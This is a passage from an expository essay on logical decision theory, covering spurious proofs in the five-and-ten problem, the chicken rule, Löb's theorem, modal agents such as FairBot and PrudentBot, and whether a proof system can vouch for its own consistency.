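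*Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes asking what would happen if one took an action, while deciding whether to take it, from asking whether another agent ought to have acted differently. The maximizing agent's conditionals address the first question. "Optimal" here concerns whether another agent would have done better, not whether this one would have done better with a different action. The optimality result can therefore show that the agent does well compared with other agents without settling what, if anything, makes its beliefs about untaken actions correct.

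### Where the guarantee stops

The result lets us choose the proof system after seeing the problem, and no single system works for every problem. Consider a universe with two actions, left and right, that computes which action the maximizing agent with proof system PA would take there. It pays 5 to any agent that takes the same action and 10 to any agent that takes the other. This problem is extensional because the payoff depends only on the agent's action. The PA agent gets 5 whatever it does, and PA can prove this.

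Let its list be 10, 5 and let it check left first. As nothing it does yields 10, the checks at 10 succeed only for an action that PA refutes, and the first check at 5 always succeeds. We get

A=left ↔ (□(A=right) or ¬□(A=left)),

which is the formula from the case with the unreachable 100. The agent goes left and gets 5, while a program that always goes right gets 10. PA+2 proves that the PA agent goes left. A maximizing agent that searches in PA+2 can therefore prove that right pays 10, and it goes right. But we can write another universe that does the same to the PA+2 agent.

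Extensionality is the more restrictive condition. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem puts the million in the closed box if and only if PA proves that the agent takes one box. Two agents that both take one box can fare differently, because PA may prove it of one and not of the other. Suppose the maximizing agent searches in PA with the list 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000, 0, and checks one box before two. In the chain of worlds, it takes one box at world 1, both boxes at worlds 2 and 3, and one box at world 4. From world 5 on, every check fails and the agent takes its default action.

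Since PA is sound, this is also what the agent really does. For instance, "if the agent takes one box, it gets 1,000,000" requires that whenever the agent takes one box, PA proves that it does, and this fails at world 4. PA does not prove that the agent takes one box, so the predictor leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets 1,000 if its default is to take both boxes and nothing if its default is to take one. A program whose only instruction is "take one box" gets the million. Being unpredictable to PA protected the agent in the five-and-ten universe, but here it keeps the agent from getting the million.

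One proposed improvement is to let the proof system grow during the search. In ordinary modal UDT, a later search cannot prove that the earlier ones failed, because it has no axiom stating that their proof system is consistent. "Escalating" modal UDT adds such an axiom each time a search fails, so later searches can prove that the earlier ones failed. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives a universe where a predictor cannot foresee the escalating agent's action, even though the predictor's system is higher in the series than any the agent uses. It also gives a universe where the escalating agent does worse than a program that always takes the same action.

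Even a suitable definition of optimality is hard to find in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff depends on an opponent that reasons about the agent's code. Barasz and colleagues show that for any two modal agents that behave differently, a third cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So no modal agent can do at least as well as every other against all opponents. They also describe a slow cooperator for each number K, which defects at the lowest K+1 worlds of the chain whatever the other player does. They state, without giving the full proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with these slow cooperators once K is large enough.

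## What change to the agent makes the good outcome lead to the action?

In five-and-ten, the maximizing agent avoids harmful spurious proofs because it tries the highest utilities first. An older design uses an explicit instruction called the chicken rule: if T proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent takes that action at once. The name comes from the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves first loses. Taking the action would make the proved statement false, so a sound T can never prove that the agent avoids an action.

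### An agent that defies predictions about itself

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes an agent that Slepnev devised with Vladimir Nesov. Nesov recalls in the comments that he found the agent's rule in April of that year, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The rule gave a much cleaner result once Slepnev suggested letting the agent consult an oracle.

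```
A():
    1. if T proves A() ≠ a for some action a: return a
    2. for each action a, find a utility u such that
           T proves A() = a → U() = u
    3. return the action with the highest u found in step 2
```

Slepnev's agent gives up if step 2 finds no proof of some action's utility, but this never happens in five-and-ten.

Slepnev used a halting oracle, which reports whether a given program ever stops. The agent asks only about programs that search for a proof in T of some sentence, so it learns from each answer whether T proves that sentence. A commenter doubted that an oracle could answer questions about programs that call the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent asks only about proof searches, and that T needs to prove very little about the oracle. His result seems to require only that T can prove that the same question always gets the same answer.

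His example is Newcomb's problem, with the prediction again modelled as a call to the agent. Action 1 takes only the closed box, and action 2 takes both. Two lemmas determine what the agent does:

- **Lemma 1:** T proves A=1 → U=1,000,000 and A=2 → U=1,000.
- **Lemma 2:** if T is sound, it proves no other utility for either action.

Lemma 1 follows from the universe's code alone. For Lemma 2, suppose that T also proved A=1 → U=42. U cannot be both 42 and 1,000,000, so T would prove A≠1. Step 1 would then make the agent take the action that T had refuted, so T would have proved a false sentence, which is impossible if T is sound. So in step 2 the agent finds 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, and it takes one box.

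The same two lemmas work for five-and-ten. T proves A=5 → U=5 and A=10 → U=10 from the universe's code. If T also proved A=10 → U=0, it would prove A≠10, and the agent would take an action that T had proved it doesn't take. This can't happen if T is sound, so step 2 finds 5 for the five and 10 for the ten, and the agent takes the ten.

One commenter pointed out that a program whose only instruction is "return 1" also solves Newcomb's problem. Unlike that program, Slepnev's agent works unchanged in many universes.

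### What the rule adds to the argument for the ten

The matching argument for the ten needed T + (A=10) to be consistent, meaning that T must not refute taking the ten. For the default agent, this assumption was equivalent to the conclusion. The chicken rule lets us derive it from the soundness of T. If T refutes any action, the agent takes the first refuted action it comes to, so T has proved something false. A sound T therefore refutes neither action.

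A proof that the ten pays ten can then lead the agent to take the ten, as Rischel expected. T proves only the true outcome for each bill, so the agent compares 5 with 10. The weak reading, "if T proves A=10 → U=10, then A=10", is true for this agent as long as the five pays less. We need to assume that T is sound only to predict what the agent does, and the agent does not have to believe it.

The drawback is that T can't prove the same prediction. If T proved A=10, it would also prove A≠5, and the agent would take the five. The agent is a deterministic program, but Slepnev describes its determinism as "just out of the formal system's reach."

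In the comments under Demski and Garrabrant's post, Shmi asked how a program could act contrary to its own algorithm. Shmi suggested that if we analyze the code and conclude that the program takes the five, but it then takes the ten, our analysis was wrong and we need a better analyzer. Nesov answered that it is trivial to write a program that takes a prediction as input and does something other than what was predicted. Running such a program never produces a real contradiction, but an accurate predictor cannot give it a prediction. The chicken rule is a program of this kind, and T is the predictor.

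Because T refutes no action, T + (A=a) is a consistent theory for every action a, and we can read it as describing a world where the agent takes a. One commenter on Slepnev's post first thought that this solved a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, then found it less interesting. We could get the same theories by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that T cannot analyze, but we would have to find every copy of the agent in the world, which is the problem we were trying to solve.

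### Why T has to be sound and not just consistent

The first version of Slepnev's post concluded that if T proved the agent would not take some action, the agent would make T inconsistent by taking it. A reader called Misha pointed out the mistake, and Slepnev changed "inconsistent" to "unsound".

Suppose the agent tests the five first and T proves A≠10. T is then inconsistent only if it also proves A=10. T can prove that it proves A≠10, because it can check that proof. But the agent tests the ten only if the test for the five fails, so to prove A=10, T would also have to prove that it has no proof of A≠5. A consistent T never proves that a sentence has no proof in T.

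For example, let T be PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent if PA is, and it proves the following:

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □⊥ | a contradiction in PA is also a contradiction in T |
| 2 | □(A≠5) | line 1, since everything follows from a contradiction |
| 3 | A=5 | line 2 and the agent's first test |
| 4 | A≠10 | line 3 |

Since T is consistent and proves A=5, it doesn't prove A≠5, so the first test fails. The second test succeeds because of line 4, and the agent takes the ten. T has therefore proved a false statement, A=5, without contradicting itself. The agent gets the better bill only by luck, because it stops at step 1 and never compares the payoffs.

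If the agent tests the ten first, the same proof with the bills exchanged makes it take the five:

| Tested first | T inconsistent | T consistent but proves its own inconsistency | T does not prove its own inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| the five | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| the ten | 10 | 5 | 10 |

A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proved the general version of the result in the middle column. When the agent has only two actions, it takes the one it tests second, whatever the payoffs.

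Slepnev's original word "inconsistent" was in fact correct for the first action that the agent tests. He derived this himself in the comments. Call that action a:

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(A≠a) → A=a | the agent's code |
| 2 | □□(A≠a) → □(A=a) | line 1, checking and combining |
| 3 | □(A≠a) → □□(A≠a) | internal checking |
| 4 | □(A≠a) → □(A=a) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(A≠a) → □⊥ | line 4, since A=a and A≠a contradict each other |

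So a consistent T never refutes the first action, a. The commenter showed that if T refutes the second action, b, then T + Con(T) is inconsistent. By line 5, T + Con(T) proves that T does not refute a, so it proves □(A≠b) → A=b. If T proved A≠b, then T + Con(T) would prove both A≠b and A=b.

The same argument extends to more actions, with one more consistency axiom for each, as in the series PA+1, PA+2 and so on. Soundness makes all of these axioms true, so soundness is enough for any number of actions.

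Slepnev confirmed to a reader that the agent's own system cannot prove Lemma 2. The lemma concludes that certain sentences have no proof in T, and a consistent T never proves a conclusion of that kind. Another commenter thought this was a flaw in the result. He argued that since we have just proved that the agent takes one box, a system that could follow our proof would prove A≠2, the agent would then take both boxes, and the system would be unsound. Others pointed out in reply that we reason about the agent in one system while the agent searches for proofs in another. If the agent searches in PA, we can carry out the proof in a stronger system such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. We could also let the agent search in ZFC, but then we would have to assume that ZFC is sound.

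### Why the rule has to cover every action

Benson-Tilsen shows that something like the chicken rule is unavoidable for the agents described earlier, which go through a list of utilities for each action and record the first one they can prove. Suppose we know the possible actions and outcomes, but not which action leads to which outcome. The only search order that guarantees the best available outcome starts every list with the highest possible utility, or with a formal symbol for infinity if there is no highest one. A refuted action then gets the top score, so the agent would take an action that T had refuted, as the chicken rule also requires.

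An agent can go wrong if it applies the rule to the five but not to the ten. If T does not refute the five, this agent looks for a provable utility for each bill, trying the lowest utilities first, and takes the bill with the higher provable utility.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(A≠10) → □(A=10 → U=0) | the conditional is true if A is not 10 |
| 2 | □(A≠10) → A=5 | the agent's code |
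| 3 | □(A≠10) → A≠10 | line 2 |
| 4 | A≠10 | line 3, Löb's theorem |

Line 2 covers two cases. If T proves that the agent does not take the five, the chicken rule makes the agent take it. Otherwise, the agent records 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, so it takes the five. As with the default agent, the proof does not use what the ten actually pays.

An agent that applies the rule to the ten but not to the five takes the ten in the original universe. But if the five paid a million, the same argument with the bills exchanged would show that T refutes the five, and the agent would still take the ten. An agent that omits the rule for some action may do well in one universe, but it misses that action in another where the action pays the most.

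The general argument has the same structure. Suppose an agent does something else if T proves that it won't take action a. Then T can prove □(A≠a) → A≠a from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem T proves A≠a. We can then raise the payoff for a without affecting the proof. A complete version has to allow for agents whose reaction also depends on what T proves about their other actions. It also assumes that the agent learns about the universe only by checking which conditionals T proves, that it always reaches a decision, and that T can prove what each action pays.

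### Problems with the rule

Benson-Tilsen still calls the rule unappealing, because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own source code would keep the rule.

The rule is also hard to carry over to probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any action that has probability zero, which would keep the agent from dividing by zero. In a framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues, however, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number.

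There are also universes where the rule itself misleads the agent. Suppose the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10, except that the ten pays nothing if T proves that the agent does not take it. A sound T never proves this about an agent with the chicken rule, so the exception never applies, and the ten seems to be the right choice. The chain of worlds shows what the agent does if it tests the five first:

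| World | □(A≠5) | □(A≠10) | Action | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | false | true | 10 | 0 |
| 3 and above | false | false | 5 | 5 |

The agent takes the ten only at world 2, where it does so in defiance of a proof that it won't, and the exception makes the ten pay nothing there. So A=10 → U=0 holds at every world, and T proves it without proving that the agent doesn't take the ten. If T is sound, the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the five. A program whose only instruction is "take the ten" gets 10.

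The order of the tests can also cause trouble between two agents. Slepnev's proof carries over to the prisoner's dilemma if both players run exactly the same program, because T then proves that they act alike. But suppose the first player tests defection before cooperation, and the second tests cooperation before defection. A player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

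At world 1, T refutes everything, so the first player defects and the second cooperates. If T is sound, any conditional it proves must also hold at world 1. T can therefore prove only a utility of 5 for the first player's defection and only a utility of 0 for the second player's cooperation. If the first player found a utility for both of its actions, it would defect, since 5 is the highest payoff. It would then get 5, which requires the second player to cooperate. But the second player would never choose to cooperate for 0, because defecting always pays more. So the first player fails to find a utility for at least one action, and gives up. In the comments, Slepnev acknowledged that he had no good account of games between non-identical players.

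*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that a spurious proof might not mention the agent's action. Its example is an agent that pictures the number it will select just before selecting it, and never at any other time. From a brain scan, we might prove that the agent will picture a 5 without first proving that it will take the five. We can also prove that if it takes the ten, it pictures a 10. So if it took the ten, it would picture both numbers, which is a contradiction from which we can prove any payoff for the ten. The post also gives a version in which a perfect predictor's forecast replaces the picture.

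This objection does not work against Slepnev's agent. If T proves that the agent pictures only a 5, and that taking the ten would require picturing a 10, then T also proves A≠10. The oracle reports every theorem of T, even those with indirect proofs, so the rule applies.

It does work against an agent that looks through proofs one at a time. Scott Garrabrant makes a related point in the comments under Demski and Garrabrant's post. The chicken rule was designed for a deductively closed system, one that includes everything that follows from what it has already proved. A theorem prover without this property might produce "I take 5 and 1+1=2" without ever producing "I take 5" by itself. The longer sentence is enough to complete the Löbian argument, but the rule does not respond to it.

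*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* also calls the rule a hack, because it prevents one contradiction without defining what a counterfactual is. The oracle does not resolve this criticism, and the universe with the exception for the ten supports it.

### Can the agent recognize an honest conditional?

Another approach is to leave out the rule and make the agent ignore spurious conditionals. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested calling P → Q "silly" if its shortest proof works by refuting P or proving Q outright. Slepnev replied that somebody could make an agent using such a criterion fall into Löbian traps by tweaking the formal system so that some proofs are longer than others. Any guarantee would then depend on the order in which the agent lists proofs.

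Another commenter proposed ranking the agent's knowledge. To consider taking the ten, the agent starts with "I take the ten" and adds what it knows, from facts about the universe first to its own source code last, discarding anything that leads to a contradiction. It would keep "the ten pays ten" and discard whatever part of its code implies that it takes the five. Slepnev found the idea new but saw a difficulty in separating the agent from the rest of the universe. Nobody knew how to use the code of a universe and the code of an agent to find everything in the universe that depends on what the agent does.

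### Random exploration

Gurkenglas, who had answered Rischel's question, proposed a repair in the same comment section. The agent chooses a nonzero probability for each bill instead of choosing a bill outright. To do this, it searches for a proof that its utility is some particular linear function of these probabilities, then picks the best probabilities according to that function.

Suppose the agent finds a spurious proof that the five is worth 5 and the ten is worth 0. The agent would then make the probability of taking the ten as small as possible, say ε. If the spurious claim were true, the average payoff would be 5(1−ε), or 5−5ε. But the ten really pays 10, so the average is 5(1−ε) + 10ε, or 5+5ε. The spurious claim would be false even though the agent acted on it, so we can no longer show that it is true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

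Garrabrant replied that this agent actually takes the ten now and then. Mere uncertainty about its action would not help, because the uncertainty would be unjustified. An agent that explores this way will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off.

Gurkenglas answered that ε is an infinitesimal, so the exploratory action never happens and ε serves only to stop the agent from dividing by zero. Garrabrant compared this to giving the agent an endless string of private random bits and having it explore only if all of them are 0. If the bits affect nothing else in the world, then conditioning on them is like changing the agent's action from outside. This amounts to causal decision theory, which judges an action by the effects of changing that action alone.

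Causal decision theory gives the right answer in five-and-ten but gives up the million in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor's copy of the agent has its own random bits, the agent can explore taking both boxes while the copy still takes one. The agent then finds that taking both gains a thousand dollars. Slepnev made a related point in 2011, when a commenter suggested random actions. He said the repair would work as intended only if all copies of the agent used correlated random numbers, which he thought unrealistic in problems like the prisoner's dilemma.

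Garrabrant also questioned the assumption that utility is linear. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if they match. Suppose the opponent can predict the agent's probability p of choosing heads, but not the choice itself. The opponent plays heads if p is less than 1/2 and tails otherwise, so the agent's chance of winning is p when p is less than 1/2 and 1−p otherwise, which is not linear in p. Gurkenglas replied that each value of p should count as a separate action, and that the agent would then correctly choose 1/2. Garrabrant was concerned that the agent needs a way to discover which of these cases it is in, which the proposal takes as given.

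His next example has two agents with identical source code, each facing its own five-and-ten problem. If they take different bills, both get nothing. Let p be an agent's probability of taking the ten. Since T proves that the twins act alike, it proves that the utility is 5+5p. If T also proves that the twin takes the five, it proves that the utility is 5−5p, because taking the ten would cause a mismatch. Garrabrant assumed that the agent defaults to the five when it finds two conflicting functions. A proof that both take the five would therefore lead both to take the five, and by Löb's theorem, T has such a proof. The agent ignores proofs about its own action, but it still uses the same proof about its twin.

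In the thread's last comment, Gurkenglas replied that the twins have separate random bits, so T cannot prove that they always act alike, only that they match with probability 1−2ε+2ε². The expected utility is then 10(1−ε)² + 5ε², which differs only infinitesimally from 10.

This reply shows that both agents do well if both nearly always take the ten, but it does not rule out that both nearly always take the five. In that case, an agent that explores the ten on its own almost certainly causes a mismatch and gets nothing, so the five looks better. With independent random bits, each agent learns what happens if it alone changes its action, but not what would happen if the program they share were different.

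Garrabrant suggested that the agent could instead respond to conflicting functions by taking an action that exposes the conflict. He noted that this is very similar to the chicken rule, and that an agent with such a rule hardly needs the rest of the proposal.

### Replacing the agent with a pointer to itself

A different repair changes the sentences that the agent tries to prove. The universe becomes a function that takes an agent as input, and the agent receives a pointer to itself. From this pointer, it can build a modified agent that returns a chosen bill in the present situation and otherwise behaves as before. Write U(five) and U(ten) for the universe's output with the two modified agents. The default agent then looks for a proof of

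U(five) = x and U(ten) = y, with x greater than y.

These sentences do not mention what the original agent does. T proves U(five) = 5 and U(ten) = 10 by running two very simple programs, and the fact that the agent takes the five no longer makes "the ten pays nothing" true. A proof of U(ten) = 0 would now contradict a theorem of T. The agent therefore takes the five only if T is inconsistent:

A=10 ↔ Con(T).

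The default agent takes the ten if T is consistent, and it needs no chicken rule or change to its fallback to do so. T still cannot prove that the agent takes the ten.

The objection is that replacing the agent's action in this way is a causal intervention, which requires the boundary between agent and world that the proof search was meant to avoid. If Newcomb's predictor calls the same agent, the replacement also changes the prediction, and the agent takes one box. In Nesov's variant, where the predictor runs a different program with the same output, the agent takes both boxes, as it would with simple substitution.

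The modified agents also behave differently from the original when an opponent reads their code. Suppose an agent with a self-pointer plays the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that cooperates only if its own cooperation makes the other player cooperate. Each modified agent always makes the same move, so the opponent defects against both. The original agent concludes that it should defect as well, and the two players miss the chance to cooperate.

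## Could the agent assume or prove its own consistency after all?

The agent with a pointer to itself takes the ten if T is consistent, but T cannot prove that the agent takes the ten. Anyone who trusts T already believes Con(T), so it seems natural to add it as an axiom. The effect depends on whether an observer uses the new axiom to reason about the agent or the agent uses it in its own search.

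### An observer who trusts T

Let T+1 be T plus the axiom Con(T), and let T+2 be T+1 plus the axiom Con(T+1). Suppose the agent searches for proofs in T while an observer reasons about the agent in T+1.

In the simplest case, that is enough to prove that the maximizing agent takes the ten. With the unreachable 100 on the list, the observer needs T+2.

The observer, reasoning in T+1, can also prove the strong reading, □Q → A=10, for the default agent, because it is equivalent to Con(T). The observer therefore proves □Q → Q. Löb's theorem does not turn this into a proof of A=10, because it requires a system to prove the conditional about its own proofs, and here T+1 proves it about proofs in T. The observer in fact proves A=5, as T does, so all that follows from the strong reading is that T does not prove Q.

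### An agent that searches the stronger system

Now let the default agent itself search T+1, and write □₁X for "T+1 proves X". The agent still takes the five. T can prove this without the new axiom:

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □₁(A=5) → A=5 | the agent's code |
| 2 | □(A=5) → □₁(A=5) | a proof in T is also a proof in T+1 |
| 3 | □(A=5) → A=5 | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | A=5 | line 3, Löb's theorem |

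For this agent, the strong reading is □₁Q → A=10. The derivation that reduced the old strong reading to Con(T) reduces this one to Con(T+1). The agent has been given Con(T), but it now needs Con(T+1), which T+1 cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem.

We could put the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on into a single system, T+ω. A program can list all these axioms, so Löb's theorem holds for T+ω too, and the same four-line argument shows that a default agent searching T+ω for proofs takes the five. T+ω proves that each numbered system is consistent, but not the general statement that all of them are. That statement is equivalent to the consistency of T+ω, since a proof uses only finitely many axioms. Barasz and colleagues give "PA+ω is consistent" as an example of a sentence that none of the systems PA+n can decide.

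### A system that vouches for itself

According to Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of the paper on FairBot, a system that assumes its own consistency is inconsistent. This would prevent the agent from skipping the whole series by assuming that the system it is using, new axiom included, is consistent. LaVictoire was replying to a reader who suggested something close to this in the comments on LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted much of this work.) LaVictoire also said that PA + Con(PA) would have the same difficulty as PA.

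The diagonal lemma lets us write such an axiom. It gives a sentence C for which T proves

C ↔ Con(T + C).

Let S be T with C as an axiom. S proves Con(S), which is the conditional "if S proves ⊥, then ⊥". By Löb's theorem, S proves ⊥.

We can also see that T refutes C:

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C ↔ ¬□¬C | T + C is consistent exactly when T does not refute C |
| 2 | ¬C ↔ □¬C | line 1 |
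| 3 | ¬C | line 2, Löb's theorem |

So ¬C is a Henkin sentence, like A=5 for the default agent. For that agent, A=10 is the same kind of axiom as C, since T proves that A=10 holds exactly when T + (A=10) is consistent.

An agent that searched S would find a proof of every statement it looked for. The default agent would take the five as before. The maximizing agent would stop at its first check and take whichever bill it tests first, so in the simplest case it would lose the ten it gets by searching T.

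A second reader thought the suggestion had been misread, and that the agent was meant to act only if it could prove "if I am consistent, then this is good". That rule is harmless, because T proves Con(T) → X exactly when T+1 proves X. But an agent that follows it is just searching for proofs in T+1, and we have already seen how the default agent behaves when it does that.

The same problem arises when a program has to decide whether to trust another one. LaVictoire's introduction describes a hypothetical AI called Deep Thought 1.0 that acts only when it can prove that the consequences are good. It is considering whether to build a more capable successor, whose actions it cannot foresee, so it needs to know that the successor's deductions are reliable. But if the successor reasons in the same system or a stronger one, Deep Thought 1.0 can prove this only if its own system is unreliable. Gödel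 machines, designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, are programs that rewrite their own code once they prove that the rewrite is useful. According to a MIRI paper quoted in a comment, they meet the same obstacle even if the rewrite only slightly changes the proof searcher.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum post, proposes that an agent believe its logic L is sound, as people do, without making that belief an axiom of L. The belief is instead about what L's symbols refer to. A critic in the comments replied that the agent can't use the belief until it is stated in some form. Adding the axiom "L is sound" gives a new system that can prove L is sound but can't prove the same of itself. Adding "L and this very belief are sound" gives a system that proves its own consistency. The post's author answered that the agent need not reason any differently, and the critic then asked how the proposal helps.

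The critic's question is serious in the five-and-ten problem. If the agent's belief in its own consistency does not affect its search, the default agent finds the same proof and takes the same bill as it would without the belief.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) drop proof as the standard of trust and instead study agents that maximize expected utility, following Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch conditions under which such an agent would never strictly prefer to modify itself. One of their results assumes that the agent never settles on a policy in which each action looks best given the others but another policy would do better overall. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

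### Asking for a proof of consistency

A program can also run into Gödel's theorem because of what it is told to search for. Suppose a self-driving car chooses between a fast road and a slow road. It goes through sentences such as "if I take the fast road, I arrive at three, and if I take the slow road, I arrive at two". For each one, it looks for a proof that the sentence is consistent with its model of the world, and it acts on the first sentence for which it finds such a proof.

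If the model is a consistent theory T, the car never finds a proof that T + X is consistent, even when X is "2 + 2 = 4". Such a proof would also show that T is consistent, which T cannot prove. If T is inconsistent, every sentence passes the check.

An oracle for consistency would not fix the design, because a sentence and its negation can each be consistent with T, and a car that accepted every such sentence could accept both. The car could instead search for a proof of the sentence itself, but if the sentence above comes first in that search, the car takes the slow road by the usual Löbian argument.

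### Trusting a weaker system

Con(PA) can still be useful as an axiom to an agent that needs to understand another agent's search in PA. Barasz and colleagues build such an agent for the prisoner's dilemma.

FairBot needs a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates, so it cooperates with DefectBot only if PA is inconsistent, and PA proves

"FairBot defects against DefectBot" ↔ Con(PA).

FairBot also has a different weakness. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, even though FairBot would do better by defecting. Barasz and colleagues deny that this kindness is worth keeping. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could have mutated into something far worse but was never going to. Nobody with the cold feels obliged to repay the virus by going out and infecting friends.

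PrudentBot avoids the mistake by asking two questions. It cooperates with an opponent if

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The second condition excludes CooperateBot but must let FairBot through. For FairBot, it requires proving Con(PA), which is an axiom of PA+1 but cannot be proved in PA.

If PrudentBot used PA for both questions, it would defect against DefectBot exactly when PA is consistent. To cooperate with a copy of itself, it would then need PA to prove Con(PA). PA cannot prove this, so PrudentBot would defect against its copy. PA+1 does prove Con(PA), so when PrudentBot uses PA+1 for the second question, "PrudentBot cooperates with its copy" is equivalent to "PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with its copy." By Löb's theorem, the two copies cooperate.

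| Game | What the first player does | Equivalent to | First system that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperates | a theorem | PA |
| FairBot against DefectBot | defects | Con(PA) | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | cooperates | a theorem | PA |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | cooperates | a theorem | PA |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | defects | Con(PA) | PA+1 |
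| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | defects | Con(PA+1) | PA+2 |

In the last row, PA+1 would have to prove that CooperateBot defects, which is possible only if PA+1 is inconsistent. An observer therefore needs PA+2 to predict the result. PrudentBot uses the consistency of PA but never has to prove the consistency of PA+1, the strongest system it searches.

The extra axiom does not make PrudentBot easier to exploit, because PrudentBot never cooperates without a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates. Barasz and colleagues note that using PA+n with a much larger n for the second question would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe.

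Agents do not even have to agree about Con(PA) to cooperate. A FairBot that searches PA+1 cooperates with one that searches PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Each FairBot's system contains PA, so PA proves the statement "if PA proves that they both cooperate, then they both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that they both cooperate. The default agent took the five when we strengthened its system for the same reason, because the Löbian proof was already available in the part that did not change.

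### Other formulas for "provable"

Gödel's second theorem is about a particular sentence, ¬□⊥, in which □ meets the three derivability conditions. Whittle (2017) argues in *Proving Unprovability* that people often exaggerate the theorem's reach and that the conditions are "far from non-negotiable". If we accept a theory, we normally accept that it is consistent, so it would be strange if we could not express that confidence in any reasonable theory.

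However, giving up the conditions in order to prove consistency also means losing Löb's theorem. Suppose that a consistent system proves ¬□\*⊥ for some other formula □\*. This sentence is equivalent to □\*⊥ → ⊥, and the system does not prove ⊥. So Löb's theorem fails for □\*, because the system proves □\*P → P when P is ⊥ but does not prove P. The argument for the ten needs both a consistency statement and Löb's theorem, and no consistent system can have both for the same formula.

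Under Rosser's formula, a proof of X counts only if no disproof of X is as short or shorter. PA can prove that 0=1 is not provable in this sense. Since PA has a short proof of 0≠1, a proof of 0=1 would count only if it were shorter than that, and PA can verify that none of the finitely many shorter strings is a proof of 0=1.

In Solomon Feferman's approach, a proof counts only if all axioms no longer than the longest one it uses form a consistent set. Since 0=1 never follows from a consistent set, PA easily proves that 0=1 is not provable in this sense either.

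If PA is consistent, both formulas pick out exactly the ordinary theorems of PA. They break different derivability conditions:

| Formula | Checking | Combining | Internal checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | holds | holds | holds |
| Rosser's | holds | at least one of these two fails | at least one of these two fails |
| Feferman's | holds | holds | fails |

Logicians have built some versions of Rosser's formula that satisfy combining and others that satisfy internal checking, but no version can satisfy both.

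Feferman's formula meets the checking condition because, for each finite set of its own axioms, PA proves that the set is consistent. It also meets the combining condition, because given a proof of X → Y and a proof of X, the larger of the two sets of axioms contains the smaller, so Y follows from a consistent set. The condition that fails must therefore be internal checking. It held for □ because testing one text can confirm that "some text is a proof of X". Feferman's formula also requires a set of axioms to be consistent, which is a claim about all texts.

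Whittle objects that such formulas "change the subject". PA proves that 0=1 lacks some property, and if PA is consistent, that property happens to belong to the same sentences as provability. We could also build consistency into a system by putting the restriction into its definition of a proof. Whittle does this to the system of Gottlob Frege's *Grundgesetze*, which is known to be contradictory. The modified system is consistent, but its consistency is no reason to trust it.

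These formulas do not help with the strong reading if the agent responds to ordinary proofs. To use them, T would have to prove that Rosser's formula and □ are equivalent when applied to ⊥, and it would then prove Con(T).

We could instead reprogram the agent, so that it takes the five if A=5 is provable in Rosser's sense and otherwise takes the ten. Write □\* for Rosser's formula. T can now prove both of the conditions that Gurkenglas considered:

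- □\*(A=5) → A=5, from the agent's code
- □\*(A=10) → A=10, because a sentence and its negation cannot both have the shorter proof

The missing premise is now provable, but without Löb's theorem it does not yield A=10. The argument for the five also fails at its last step. The code still gives A=5 ↔ □\*(A=5), but this no longer determines what the agent does, since T proves the corresponding equivalence for both the true sentence 0=0 and the false sentence 0=1. The same holds for Feferman's formula, with combining used to show that A=5 and A=10 are not both provable in his sense.

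Whittle proposes adding to T a new predicate Pr, intended to mean "provable in the extended system", and two rules for using it. From a proof of X, one may infer Pr(X), and from a proof of ¬X, one may infer ¬Pr(X). If T is sound, so is the extended system, and it proves ¬Pr(⊥). A more elaborate version also proves the general claim that no sentence and its negation are both provable.

This is the best candidate so far, because Pr is meant to express provability itself. But the agent's search is a computation, and formalizing its code gives the arithmetical formula for provability in the extended system, which still meets the derivability conditions. If the extended system could prove that Pr and this formula agree about ⊥, it would prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense, so it cannot make the connection that the argument for the ten requires.

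A few systems much weaker than PA, including some that do not assume every number has a successor, do prove their own consistency in a more ordinary sense. Löb's theorem must fail for these systems, so our argument for the five, as given, would not apply to an agent that searched one of them. However, every T considered here contains PA.

### Consistency one proof at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov has argued since 2019 that PA does prove its own consistency, if we state consistency in the right way. *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) accepts Gödel's theorems but disputes the assumption that one sentence, Con(PA), has to represent consistency.

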